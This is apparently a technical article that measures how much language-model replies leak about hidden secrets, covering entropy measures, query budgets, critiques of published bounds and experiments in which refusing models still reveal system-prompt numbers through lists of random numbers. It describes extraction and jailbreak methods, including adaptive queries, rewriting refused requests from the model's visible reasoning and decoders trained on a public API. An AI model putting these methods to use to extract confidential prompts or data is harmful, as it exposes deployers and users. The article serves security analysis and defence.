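For each possible reply *y*, the attacker picks the most likely value of the secret. The formula then averages the attacker's chance of being right over all replies. In *Beyond Epsilon*, Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) show that this quantity is exactly the expected success rate of an attacker who sees one output and makes one guess. They study protecting personal data by adding noise before a company collects it, but the calculation is the same for any secret and output.

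Min-entropy converts these chances into bits:

H∞(X) = −log₂ max p(x)

H∞(X|Y) = −log₂ V(X|Y)

The min-entropy leakage is H∞(X) − H∞(X|Y). It equals the number of times that the output doubles the attacker's chance of a correct guess.

The key begins with a min-entropy of 128 bits, since each value has a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸. If the assistant reveals it half the time, the attacker's chance afterwards is ½ plus a negligible amount for lucky guesses after a refusal. The remaining min-entropy is therefore 1 bit, and the leakage is about 127 bits. The measures now separate the two leaks:

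| Leak from a 128-bit key | Conditional entropy | Chance of a correct guess | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole key, half the time | 64 bits | 1 in 2 | 127 bits |
| Half the key, every time | 64 bits | 1 in 2⁶⁴ | 64 bits |

The formula averages the chances of success before taking the logarithm. If it took the logarithm for each reply first, it would average the 0 bits after a disclosure with the 128 bits after a refusal. The result would be 64 bits, and the difference between the two leaks would disappear again.

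For the two-digit secret, a reply that reveals the first digit raises the attacker's chance of guessing correctly from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, which is a min-entropy leakage of 3.32 bits. This matches the earlier Shannon entropy result because the possible values are equally likely both before and after the reply.

Min-entropy also has a narrow view of success, since it assumes that the attacker makes one guess and gains nothing unless it is exactly right. The competitor might be content to know the maximum discount to within 2 percentage points. If he thinks that every whole number from 1 to 20 is equally likely, he has a 5 per cent chance of guessing the exact figure but a 25 per cent chance of coming close enough. Gonze and colleagues allow for this with a gain function g(w,x), which states how much the attacker benefits from the guess *w* when the true value is *x*. His best expected gain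 before seeing any output is

V_g(X) = max over *w* of Σ p(x) g(w,x)

The leakage is the attacker's expected gain after seeing the output divided by his expected gain before seeing it. If the gain *g* is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise, this reduces to the single-guess measure.

Gonze and colleagues use an upper limit on leakage that holds whatever the attacker's aim or prior knowledge. For each possible output, they take the highest probability with which any secret produces it, then add these probabilities. An attacker's expected gain can grow by at most a factor of this sum. When all secrets are equally likely, the logarithm of the sum equals the min-entropy leakage. The 127-bit result for the key is therefore also an upper limit for attackers who want something other than the exact key.

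### Measuring a single reply

These measures average over all the replies a system might give, which suits a developer deciding whether to release an application. A monitor deciding whether to block a single reply needs a different calculation, and the obvious one can give a strange result.

Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, discuss an example from earlier work by Bielova in which a secret has three possible values, with probabilities of 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16. In the travel company's case, the competitor might be fairly sure that the maximum discount is 10 per cent, with a small chance that it is 15 or 20. His uncertainty is 0.67 bits. A reply then rules out 10 per cent and leaves the other two values equally likely, which raises his uncertainty to 1 bit. The leakage is therefore 0.67 − 1 = −0.33 bits, although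 he has learned something important.

Mutual information does not have this problem, because it averages over all possible replies. In seven cases out of eight, the reply would have confirmed the 10 per cent and removed all uncertainty. The average uncertainty afterwards is 0.125 bits, and the mutual information is positive, at 0.54 bits.

Soares and colleagues explain the negative result by separating the attacker's belief, which determines what he guesses, from the best available knowledge of the secret, which determines how likely his guess is to be right. The usual calculation combines the two. Before the reply, the competitor would have guessed 10 per cent, which was wrong. Afterwards he guesses 15 or 20 and is right half the time, so his chance of success, measured against the better knowledge, rises from 0 to ½. A monitor that used his own confidence as its baseline would have counted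 this reply as an improvement in privacy.

### Character entropy in secret scanners

Programmers also meet the word "entropy" in secret scanners, which search code and documents for passwords and keys that someone has left there by mistake. Many scanners calculate how evenly a string uses its characters:

H_char = −Σ f(c) log₂ f(c)

Here f(c) is the share of the string's characters that are *c*. The formula looks like Shannon's, but it uses character frequencies in one string instead of an attacker's probabilities for a whole secret. A string of identical characters scores 0. A string that uses all 16 hexadecimal characters equally scores 4 bits per character, the maximum for that alphabet. Randomly generated keys usually score high, so a scanner can flag strings above a threshold for someone to check.

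The key in the invented prompt scores 3.80 bits per character. Multiplying by its 32 characters gives about 122 bits, but the attacker's uncertainty about a randomly generated key is 128 bits. The first figure is lower because a short random string rarely contains every character equally often.

The two kinds of entropy can differ far more than that. The sequence 0123456789abcdef, written twice, also has 32 characters and gets the maximum score of 4 bits per character, yet an attacker might try it early. If the travel assistant reveals its real key, the attacker's uncertainty falls to 0, but the key still scores 3.80 because its characters have not changed. Character entropy therefore cannot measure how much a model leaked, though it can help a developer find a key in a system prompt before an attacker does, or help a filter detect one in a reply.

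### The entropy of a written prompt

The key has a definite entropy because a program chose it at random from a known set. A system prompt isn't written that way, so its entropy depends on the attacker's prior, which is the probability the attacker assigns to each possible prompt before sending a query.

In the discount rule example, if the competitor thinks the maximum is equally likely to be any of the eight multiples of 5 from 5 to 40 per cent, his uncertainty is 3 bits. If a former employee has told him that it is either 10 or 15 per cent, his uncertainty is 1 bit. The same reply reveals three times as much in the first case, although the prompt and the model's behaviour are identical.

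The range is much wider for a whole prompt. In Kaneko and Baldwin's theory, a hidden text of *m* characters is one of K = |Σ|ᵐ possible strings, where |Σ| is the number of characters in the alphabet. If all the strings are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ K. For a passage of 100 characters made up of 26 letters and a space, that is about 475 bits. But almost all those strings are gibberish, and an attacker knows that the prompt is in readable English. If a language model predicted the passage with an average surprise of 1 bit per character, the total would be 100 bits. An attacker with a collection of other companies' prompts could predict the standard parts even better.

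A study that reports how many bits of a system prompt leaked needs to state its prior. A uniform prior over strings gives the highest possible starting entropy and makes any disclosure look large.

The dependence on a prior is also useful because it accounts for what the attacker could have guessed. A reply stating that the assistant is polite, accurate and concise might overlap enough with a real system prompt to get a good ROUGE-L score. But it would reveal very few bits to someone who already expected those rules, and none if the model would have given the same reply without those rules in its prompt. Text overlap does not distinguish extraction from an accurate guess, which is the problem Zheng and colleagues met when models confabulated plausible instructions.

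### How a decoder bounds the uncertainty

Even with a known prior, nobody can calculate the conditional entropy for a commercial LLM directly. That would require the probability of every possible reply for every possible secret. Researchers can instead train a decoder, a program that reads a reply and gives a probability q(x|y) to each possible value of the secret. They then test it on secrets whose true values they know and calculate its cross-entropy:

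CE = −Σ p(x,y) log₂ q(x|y)

Here p(x,y) is the probability that the secret *x* and the reply *y* occur together. In practice, the researchers average −log₂ q over many test replies, where q is the probability the decoder gives to the correct value. A reply scores 1 bit if q is ½ and 2 bits if q is ¼.

Cross-entropy is at least as large as conditional entropy:

CE = H(X|Y) + D ≥ H(X|Y)

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average penalty for differences between the decoder's probabilities and the true ones. It is never negative, so the decoder's score is an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty. Subtracting the score from H(X) gives a lower bound on the mutual information, so the output leaks at least that much.

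Suppose a reply always reveals the first digit of the two-digit secret, but an imperfect decoder gives that digit a probability of only ½. With no information about the second digit, the decoder gives each value a probability of 1/10. Its cross-entropy is 1 + 3.32 = 4.32 bits. Subtracting this from the secret's entropy of 6.64 bits shows a leak of at least 2.32 bits. The true leak is 3.32 bits. A better decoder could reduce the cross-entropy to 3.32 bits, but no further.

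A poor score does not establish that a system is safe. Suppose that another decoder always gives a wrong first digit a probability of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the other nine digits. Its cross-entropy is about 13.1 bits, nearly twice the original uncertainty of 6.64 bits. Subtracting the cross-entropy from the original uncertainty gives a negative number, which reflects the decoder's confident errors and does not measure how much the model leaked.

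Cross-entropy can also be above zero when every guess is right. If a decoder always gives the correct value a probability of ¼ and every other value a lower one, its top choice is correct every time, but its cross-entropy is 2 bits. So it helps to report the share of correct guesses as well.

Fairoze and colleagues use this method to study models that refuse to state a secret. Their "channel entropy" is the sum of the decoder's average cross-entropies for each digit. It is an upper bound on the uncertainty about the whole number, because the uncertainties about the separate digits always add up to at least that much. With no leakage, a decoder that gives every digit an equal chance scores 3.32 bits per digit, or 6.64 bits for two digits.

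The bound holds for the true average, but an experiment measures a sample. For each model and length of secret, Fairoze and colleagues drew 1,000 secrets and kept 100 for testing. They report the best result from several decoders and 18 types of request. The lowest of many scores on the same test data can fall below the true value by chance, so a fresh set of secrets would give a safer estimate.

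Kaneko and Baldwin instead estimate mutual information from below. They train a small language model to distinguish real pairs of outputs and results from mismatched ones, using three formulas that each give a lower bound, and keep the highest. This has the same weakness as choosing the lowest cross-entropy, because the highest of several noisy estimates may exceed the true value.

In their experiments, X is a label that records whether the attack succeeded, not the text of the system prompt. A label with two values has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however long the prompt is. Their "leaked bits per query" are useful for estimating how many queries an attack needs, but adding them up does not give the number of bits of the prompt that the attacker has recovered.

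## How many queries does it take to extract a secret?

An attacker who gets only a hint from each reply can combine many hints. A developer who knows the most that one reply can reveal can easily calculate the minimum number of queries needed to extract the whole secret.

### A budget in bits

Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, derive this budget for an attacker who questions a company's assistant about a confidential document. Let S be the secret and O₁ to O_N the replies. The total information in the replies is the sum of what each one adds to those before it:

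I(S; O₁…O_N) = I(S; O₁) + I(S; O₂ | O₁) + … + I(S; O_N | O₁…O_N₋₁)

If no reply adds more than I bits, N replies give at most N × I bits. Removing all uncertainty about a secret of H bits therefore takes at least

N ≥ H / I

queries. A four-digit code with 10,000 equally likely values has 13.29 bits of entropy. At 0.5 bits per query, the attacker needs at least 27 queries.

An attacker who accepts some risk of a wrong answer needs fewer queries, and Fano's inequality gives the reduction. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi, 2022) uses versions of the inequality to bound how well an attacker can reconstruct training data, and Kaneko and Baldwin apply it to LLM queries.

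Suppose there are K equally likely secrets, and the attacker's final guess is wrong with probability ε. Someone who knew the truth could correct him with very little information. It would take at most 1 bit to tell him whether his guess was right and, in the share ε of cases where it was wrong, at most log₂ K more bits to identify the secret. His remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + ε log₂ K. He began with log₂ K bits of uncertainty, and the replies removed at most N × I, so

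N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

For the four-digit code, with ε = 0.1 and I = 0.5, this is (0.9 × 13.29 − 1) / 0.5 = 21.9, or 22 queries. The travel company's 128-bit key would take 229 queries at the same rate. The key has about 10³⁴ times as many possible values as the code but takes only about ten times as many queries to extract, because the number of queries grows with the logarithm of K.

These figures are minimums, and the attacker may need far more queries or never succeed. If the assistant always reveals the first 16 characters of its key and nothing else, the first reply gives 64 of the 128 bits. The minimum is then two queries, but the second reply only repeats the first.

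The value of I must also be the maximum that any query can extract, because an average over ordinary questions would make the budget too high. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the university where Kaneko and Baldwin work, suggests comparing the leak with the number of queries a service allows. At 0.5 bits per query and 60 queries an hour, an attacker could gain up to 30 bits an hour, enough for a nine-digit code. Extracting the 128-bit key would take at least four and a quarter hours from one account, but less from several.

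### The claim in *Bits Leaked per Query*

In October 2025, Kaneko and Baldwin proposed a different minimum:

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

Here I is the information that one reply gives about a target T, which could be the hidden text or whether an attack works. The formula does not include the size of the secret, so for the same I and ε, it gives the same number of queries for Ana's diabetes as for a long system prompt.

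The researchers compared the formula with attacks on seven models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The attacker tried to extract system prompts, jailbreak the models, or recover articles that the researchers had trained the models to forget. The attacker saw the answer text, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, its token probabilities, or both.

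Some attacks were adaptive, meaning each query depended on earlier replies. One adaptive method changed a query token by token to make an accepting reply more likely than a refusal, and another had an LLM rewrite requests that the target had refused. The non-adaptive attacks paraphrased prepared requests until one worked. All attacks stopped after 2,000 queries.

Kaneko and Baldwin plotted the logarithm of the number of queries against the logarithm of the information leaked, I, and fitted a straight line for each model. A slope of −1 means that doubling I halves the number of queries. The adaptive attacks had average slopes between −0.97 and −1.03, while the non-adaptive ones ranged from −0.32 to 0.26. These slopes are the paper's main evidence that the number of queries is inversely proportional to I.

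### A test of the formula

Suppose the competitor wants to know whether the travel assistant has a discount rule. He considers yes and no equally likely, and the assistant always answers truthfully. One reply gives him 1 bit, which fully answers his question. But with ε = 0.001, the formula gives log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97, so he should need at least ten queries. The theorem allows any prior and any way for the reply to depend on the secret, so this example meets its conditions and disproves it.

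The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Fano's inequality gives

N × I ≥ H(T) − h

where h is the most uncertainty that an error rate of ε can leave. Kaneko and Baldwin state that h is less than log₂(1/ε). It follows only that N × I is at least H(T) − log₂(1/ε), but they conclude that N × I is at least log₂(1/ε). They have turned a limit on the uncertainty that may remain into a requirement for information.

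For a yes-or-no secret with equally likely answers, the correct minimum is (1 − h(ε)) / I, where

h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.001, h is 0.011 bits, so one noiseless reply is enough.

The claimed formula is more reasonable when replies are noisy. Suppose each reply is right with a fixed probability, errors are independent, and the attacker asks the same question repeatedly and takes the majority answer. The table compares the number of replies the attacker needs for an error probability of at most 0.1 per cent with the numbers the two formulas give.

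| Chance that a reply is right | Bits per reply | Correct minimum | Majority vote | Claimed minimum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 2 | 9 | 19 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 35 | about 235 | 344 |
| 55% | 0.0072 | 137 | about 950 | 1,380 |

The majority vote needs fewer queries than the claimed minimum in every row, so the strict bound fails even when replies are very noisy. However, the number of queries needed still scales roughly as 1/I. A reply that is right 60 per cent of the time carries about four times as much information as one that is right 55 per cent of the time, so the attacker needs about a quarter as many. The correct minimum is valid but loose, because it stays close to 1/I however small ε becomes, while a majority vote over noisy replies needs more queries as ε falls.

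A better strategy is to stop as soon as one answer is far enough ahead, as Kaneko and Baldwin describe in a second theorem. In the last row, this would take about 350 replies on average. In these examples, log₂(1/ε)/I queries are therefore enough for a good attacker, but he could need fewer. A company that relied on this formula and allowed 1,000 queries would wrongly think it was safe from an attacker who needs 950.

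For large secrets, the claimed bound is true but weak. With ε = 0.001, the Fano bound exceeds it when there are more than about 2,000 equally likely secrets. For a 475-bit secret, such as 100 random letters and spaces, the Fano bound at 1 bit per query is 474 queries and the claimed bound is 10.

The minimum number of queries does include a log₂(1/ε) term when ε is the precision rather than the chance of failure. *Query Complexity of Bayesian Private Learning* (2019) considers someone who must locate a target to within a distance ε while hiding it from an observer. If each answer is a noiseless yes or no, it can at best halve the range of possible positions, so locating the target among 1/ε equally likely intervals takes at least log₂(1/ε) answers, the size of the secret in bits. Hiding the target takes more queries.

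Kaneko and Baldwin left the theorem and its proof unchanged in the NeurIPS 2025 version. They added an assumption that the replies are independent once the secret is fixed, but only for secrets that are continuous or have more than two values. Truthful yes-or-no replies satisfy that assumption anyway, because they have no randomness once the secret is fixed. The counterexample therefore still applies to the later version.

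### A success flag instead of the prompt

Even a correct formula would need the right value of I, and Kaneko and Baldwin's estimates concern whether an attack succeeded, not the prompt's text. Their theorem also assumes that T is one hidden value that stays the same throughout the attack, but success can change from one attempt to the next.

Suppose an assistant reveals its whole system prompt in nine out of ten independent attempts, and the attacker can always recognise success. The success flag has 0.47 bits of entropy, so the claimed minimum for ε = 0.001 is 22 queries. But three are enough, because three attempts all fail only once in 1,000 times. If the assistant reveals the prompt once in 100 attempts, the formula gives 124 queries, but the attacker needs 688. Neither calculation uses the length of the prompt.

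Cui and colleagues reused the formula in April 2026 for attacks on personal data in an agent's memory. They calculated information per query from how fast the failure rate fell with repeated attempts, and used 1.5 bits as a reference value for a large leak. On GPT-5.4, their text-only attack succeeded on the first attempt in 69.5 per cent of cases, where success meant narrowing the secret to at most 20 candidates. If the same rate held for a nine-digit number with all values equally likely, one query would reveal at least 17 bits on average. The fall in the failure rate indicates how soon an attack is likely to work, but it can greatly understate how much information a successful reply contains.

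Kaneko and Baldwin's estimates of I are also lower bounds. They call these estimates conservative, which is true for someone who wants to prove that a leak exists. But a company setting a query limit needs an upper bound, because if the true leak is larger than the estimate, an attacker may need fewer queries than the company calculated.

The slopes near −1 are still evidence that attacks need fewer queries when replies reveal more about success. But H/I has the same slope, so the fit is not evidence for the claimed formula over the ordinary budget. The fit also does not test the dependence on ε. Kaneko and Baldwin say they used GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 only for jailbreaks, but their table of slopes averages all seven models over all three kinds of attack, so it is unclear how much the results for those two models apply to system prompts.

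### Token probabilities and visible reasoning

The abstract of Kaneko and Baldwin's paper gives approximate numbers of queries for three of the settings:

| What the attacker sees | Queries needed |
|---|---:|
| Answer text | about 1,000 |
| Answer text and token probabilities | about 100 |
| Answer text and visible reasoning | a few dozen |

Token probabilities help an attacker because the text shows only which tokens the model selected. Suppose a change to a query raises the chance that the model begins to comply from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. An attacker who sees only text would probably need thousands of replies to notice, since nearly all would still be refusals. With the probabilities, one reply to each version of the query is enough. In the attack that changed queries token by token, Kaneko and Baldwin's software had to estimate probabilities by sampling whenever the model did not supply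 them.

Visible reasoning can also help an attacker, because a model may mention a hidden rule while deciding whether to answer, or write down why it is about to refuse. The LLM that rewrote requests received this reasoning as feedback, so it could address the reason for the refusal in its next attempt.

The figures in the abstract combine different kinds of attack, so they do not show how many queries it takes to extract a system prompt. The paper also gives more than one size for the effect. Its results section reports that exposing both signals cut the number of queries roughly tenfold, while its conclusion reports that the median for jailbreaks fell from thousands of queries to tens. Each attack was limited to 2,000 queries, so the experiments could not have measured a median much above that.

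Cui and colleagues found a much less consistent advantage on newer models. Their attack used either the text alone or the text plus the ten most likely tokens at each position. The table shows the percentage of secrets recovered.

| Model | Text, one attempt | With probabilities, one attempt | Text, five attempts | With probabilities, five attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.5 | 73.4 | 93.9 | 91.3 |
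| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.5 | 44.8 | 89.6 | 69.3 |

The comparison favours the text-only version, which could give up to 20 candidates, while the version with probabilities had to give a single answer. Probabilities could therefore still be useful to an attacker. The results show that the gain from them depends on the attack and the model, so a tenfold reduction in queries is not a general rule.

The two studies also found different effects of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model selects tokens. Kaneko and Baldwin lowered it from 1.0 to 0.3 and found that replies leaked less and attacks needed more queries. Cui and colleagues found little change on GPT-5.4 over the range they tested. A low temperature makes repeating the same query less useful, because the replies vary less, but it offers little protection against a query that works on the first attempt.

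### Multi-stage attacks on enterprise assistants

Balashov and colleagues apply the budget to an assistant similar to Microsoft 365 Copilot, with access to a company's documents and email. Their attacker asks a series of questions that each look harmless alone. He tracks how likely each possible secret is and chooses the question with the highest expected information gain. He may choose a less informative question if it is less likely to trigger an alarm.

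One example is a nine-digit project code, which has a billion possible values, or about 30 bits of entropy. The best yes-or-no question divides the remaining codes into two equal groups. If the model answers every question truthfully, 30 questions are always enough, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion.

The paper presents mathematical results, invented examples and reported experiments together, and they differ greatly as evidence:

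| Result | Basis |
|---|---|
| An attack needs at least H/I queries | Derived from the information gained at each step |
| An attacker recovers a whole secret in about nine steps | Illustrative graph |
| About *n* yes-or-no questions recover an *n*-bit key with over 99 per cent success | Simulation, reported without data |
| Twenty turns recover a 500-word report with 90 per cent accuracy | Simulation, reported without data |
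| A detector catches 75 per cent of attacks with 5 per cent false alarms | Measured on synthetic conversations |

The derivation is sound, but it does not show how much a real assistant leaks per reply. The graph cannot provide that figure either, and its description contains an error. Balashov and colleagues write that a system with a strong privacy defence leaks about 0.05 bits per query, and about half the secret after ten queries. Ten such replies would reveal 0.5 bits, which is half of a yes-or-no secret but less than 2 per cent of the nine-digit code. The defence is to train the model with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one training record. Balashov and colleagues say this does not prevent leaks of documents that the assistant retrieves.

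The simulations are hard to assess because Balashov and colleagues do not name the model they attacked and refer to an appendix that the paper does not contain. The paper is also inconsistent about the detector's measured success rate, which the introduction gives as 96 per cent at the same rate of false alarms.

We can at least use the budget to estimate how much the model revealed per turn in the simulated results. A 500-word report has roughly 3,000 characters. At 1 bit per character, recovering 90 per cent of it in 20 turns would take about 135 bits per turn. Yes-or-no answers could not carry that much, so the model must have given away substantial passages, averaging more than 20 words per turn.

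An attacker who asked 128 yes-or-no questions could recover a 128-bit key with 99 per cent success only if the model made no more than about one error in 12,700 answers. If each answer were right 99 per cent of the time, the attacker would get the whole key in only 28 per cent of attempts. Extra questions could be used to find and correct the errors. At that error rate each answer would carry 0.92 bits of information instead of 1, so the attacker would need at least 140 questions to remove all uncertainty about the key.

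## Can a model leak a secret it refuses to state?

A budget in bits counts everything a reply reveals about a secret, even if the reply never mentions it. A refusal, a recipe or a list of random numbers can therefore use up part of the budget if its content depends on the secret. Fairoze and colleagues looked for this effect, which they call inadvertent leakage, in a paper published in August 2026 and revised in November. Hidden text in the context window changes a model's ordinary output, and a program trained to recognise those changes can infer the text.

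### The predicate inference game

The researchers define the attack as a game between an attacker and a challenger who holds the secret. A predicate is a statement about the context window that is either true or false, such as "Ana's record of diabetes is present". In symbols, φ(c) is 1 if the statement is true of the context *c* and 0 if it is false. The game has four steps:

1. The challenger picks a model and draws a context *c* at random.
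2. The attacker sends a prompt from an allowed set and reads the reply. He does this *k* times.
3. He guesses 0 or 1.
4. He wins if his guess equals φ(c).

The allowed set can exclude every prompt that asks for the secret, so the game also covers attackers who make only ordinary requests.

Before the game, the attacker studies the same model through its public API. He writes confidential contexts of his own and fills them with secrets he has chosen, so he knows the right answer for every reply he collects. From these he estimates P(r|p,b), the probability that the prompt *p* produces the reply *r* when the predicate has the value *b*. During the game he calculates

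L_b = P(r₁|p₁,b) × P(r₂|p₂,b) × … × P(r_k|p_k,b)

for both values of *b* and guesses the one with the larger result.

Suppose the travel assistant mentions food in 30 per cent of its replies when Ana's record is in the context window and in 20 per cent when it is not. If 3 of 10 replies mention food, that result is only 1.3 times as likely with the record as without it. If 30 of 100 do, it is about 17 times as likely. Many replies can therefore provide strong evidence of the record even when each one provides very little, provided that the replies are independent once the context is fixed.

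In practice, the attacker trains a decoder to estimate these probabilities. The travel company would not see the training queries, because they go to the model's provider. Fairoze and colleagues put the cost for Claude Opus 4.6 at $134 for a two-digit secret and $4,994 for their most elaborate attack on a four-digit secret. The attacker pays once for each model and can reuse the decoder on other victims. He must know or guess which model the application uses, and he must know how many digits the secret has.

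### Results by length of secret

The researchers tested two models each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They put a random one-, two-, four- or eight-digit number in the system prompt and told the model never to reveal it. All eight models refused direct requests for the number.

The main test used 18 types of harmless task, including lists of random numbers, recipes, sports statistics and short creative paragraphs, and collected ten replies per secret and task. Most of the decoders used to guess the secrets from these replies were small fine-tuned language models. An adaptive version guessed the digits from left to right by asking for random numbers that began with the digits it had already guessed. When the researchers retrained the decoders on shuffled secrets, the advantage over chance was at most 0.02, so the method does not produce high scores by itself.

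The decoders identified every one-digit secret on six of the eight models. They also recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where random guessing would recover 1 per cent. With four digits, they recovered 82 per cent of the secrets from Claude Opus 4.6 using adaptive questions and 44 per cent without them. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, adaptive questions recovered 23 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for fixed prompts.

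The adaptive method needs one reply per digit. If four replies were enough for the 82 per cent result, Fano's inequality implies that they leaked at least 10 of the number's 13.29 bits, an average of about 2.5 bits each. That is five times the 0.5 bits per query in the earlier budget example, even though the replies appear to contain only random numbers.

With eight digits, the decoder got at most 41 per cent of the digits right on average, again on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 10 per cent by chance. It recovered the first digit most often, and did so every time on that model.

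Grok 4.1 Fast leaked some information about its secrets, although Fairoze and colleagues describe it and GPT-5.4 nano as resistant. They base this on the average over all digits, which never exceeded chance on either model for secrets of four or more digits. But with eight-digit secrets, the decoders identified the first digit more than 30 per cent of the time on Grok 4.1 Fast and every other model except GPT-5.4 nano. The 19 per cent on GPT-5.4 nano could be chance, because it is the best result from many attempts.

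These figures are all the best results from many combinations of prompt, decoder and number of queries. The most revealing prompts asked for many numbers of the same length as the secret, while open-ended writing and two-turn conversations revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets. A competitor who could persuade the travel assistant to write lists of random numbers might learn a short code from them, but these results suggest he would be unlikely to learn it from a conversation about hotels.

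### Channel entropy and digit entropy

The researchers also report channel entropy, the decoder's total cross-entropy over all the digits, which is lower when more of the secret leaks. The table gives the results for two-digit secrets. Its last column, calculated from the channel entropy, is the geometric mean of the probabilities the decoder assigned to the correct digits.

| Model | Digits correct | Channel entropy | Probability given to the correct digit |
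|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0.54 bits | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2.06 bits | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 2.94 bits | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% | 3.09 bits | 34% |
| Grok 4 | 94.5% | 5.21 bits | 16% |
| No leakage | 10% | 6.64 bits | 10% |

Recovery from Claude Opus 4.6 can be perfect even at 2.06 bits because the correct digit only has to rank first. A probability of 49 per cent is enough when nine wrong digits share the rest, but it still adds 1.03 bits per digit. For Grok 4, even 16 per cent was usually enough.

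If a decoder is right every time, no uncertainty remains and the replies have leaked all 6.64 bits. Channel entropy alone implies a leak of at least 6.64 − 2.06 = 4.58 bits, so here it understates the leak. The researchers also chose the highest accuracy and the lowest entropy separately, so the two figures for a model may come from different decoders. Choosing the best case makes a large difference. With one standard type of decoder, averaged over three training runs, the channel entropy for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 4.2 bits.

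The paper uses a second measure, normalised digit entropy, which is easy to confuse with this one. It is the Shannon entropy of the digits a model writes, divided by log₂ 10 so that it lies between 0 and 1. It measures how varied the digits are and can be calculated without a decoder or the secret.

Normalised digit entropy can be high when a model leaks its secret and low when it doesn't. Suppose a model's secret is 47, and it writes every other two-digit number equally often but never writes 47. The digits 4 and 7 become very slightly rarer, so the entropy is still 0.9999, yet a long enough list would reveal the secret by its absence. A model that answered every request with a row of sevens would have an entropy of 0 without revealing its secret.

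Fairoze and colleagues found that models rated higher on Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences, tended to write less varied digits (a rank correlation of −0.81). They suggest that more capable models leak more. The evidence for this is weak because the correlation is with digit variety, not leakage, and removing either of two models makes it statistically insignificant.

### Secrets the decoder had met before

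The researchers kept each test secret's replies out of the training data, but they drew the secrets with replacement from a small range. All ten one-digit values occurred in both the training and test sets. With two digits, the decoder had trained on all 63 of the different values in the test set. It could therefore have learned a separate signature for each value, without learning how a digit affects the output in general.

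Fairoze and colleagues consider this realistic, since an attacker can easily train on all 100 two-digit numbers. They are right, but the 100 per cent figure then shows that the decoder can recognise secrets it trained on, not that it can recover new ones. In another of their experiments, which tested ten two-digit values the decoder had not trained on, the decoder identified 70 per cent of the digits on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 43 per cent on Claude Opus 4.6 and 42 per cent on GPT-5.4. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 it identified 11 per cent, almost exactly chance, compared with 98.5 per cent in the main test. The experiment did not pick the best of many prompts and decoders, so the unfamiliar values may explain only part of the drop.

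The four-digit result on Claude Opus 4.6 is stronger in this respect. The adaptive decoders trained on 50,000 secrets, split by value so that no test number appeared in training. A decoder that recovers 82 per cent of unseen numbers must have learned something general about how a secret changes the model's output.

### Suppression

The researchers' explanation is that a model told to protect a number avoids writing it, even where it would be harmless. They call this suppression and measure it by

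S = 1 − P(secret) / 10⁻ᴺ

where P(secret) is the share of the N-digit numbers in the model's output that equal the secret, and 10⁻ᴺ is the share expected by chance. A model that never writes its secret scores 1, and one that takes no notice of it scores about 0. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.63 for two-digit secrets, so among 1,000 two-digit numbers it would write its secret about 4 times instead of 10.

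It may take a long list to reveal which number a model is avoiding. If the model chose evenly among the other 99 numbers, a list of 200 would also leave out about 13 of them by chance, so the secret would not stand out. A list of 1,000 would usually leave out only the secret. If the model strongly favours certain numbers and the secret is one of them, its absence can be noticeable in a much shorter list.

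A list of 100 random eight-digit numbers would almost never include the secret by chance, so its absence would reveal nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave away the first digit every time, so the secret must affect more than whether that exact number appears. For example, it could change how many of the numbers begin with that digit.

Across the eight models, suppression and leakage had a rank correlation of 0.95 (exact p = 0.0011), so chance is an unlikely explanation. But most of the correlation comes from the gap between models that leaked a lot and models that leaked little. Among the three models the researchers class as leaky in this analysis, the correlation falls to 0.50, which is uninformative with so few models. GPT-5.4 suppressed its secret slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6 did but leaked less.

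A better test is to put several unprotected numbers in the same context window as the secret and check whether they leak too. In one such experiment, using two-digit values that were new to the decoder, the decoder recovered 38 per cent of the secrets from Claude Opus 4.6 and 54 per cent from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it recovered the unprotected numbers at close to the chance rate of 1 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the secret between 2 and 11 times less often than the other numbers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never wrote it. Every number was equally available to the model, so the result supports the view that the leak comes from protecting a value.

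In the same experiment, the attack depended heavily on a simple context. When the secret was one line of a memory file surrounded by other numbers, the decoder still recovered it 60 per cent of the time from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 3 per cent from Claude Opus 4.6 and 1 per cent from GPT-5.4. With four-digit secrets, recovery was at most 2.3 per cent on the two models tested, even in the easiest arrangement. That is over 200 times the chance rate but far below the 82 per cent in the main results. The attacks may have differed in other ways, so the extra numbers may not explain the whole gap.

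### Instructions and training

If suppression causes the leak, a more forceful instruction should make it worse. The researchers trained a decoder on replies under their default instruction and applied it unchanged to replies under four other instructions. The table shows the percentage of digits in two-digit secrets that the decoder identified, where chance is 10 per cent.

| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
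|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Long, formal confidentiality policy | 64 | 62 | 68 |
| Strict rule, with the secret placed last | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| Default instruction | 43 | 42 | 70 |
| One short line | 5 | 17 | 69 |
| Memory file marked confidential | 4 | 8 | 66 |

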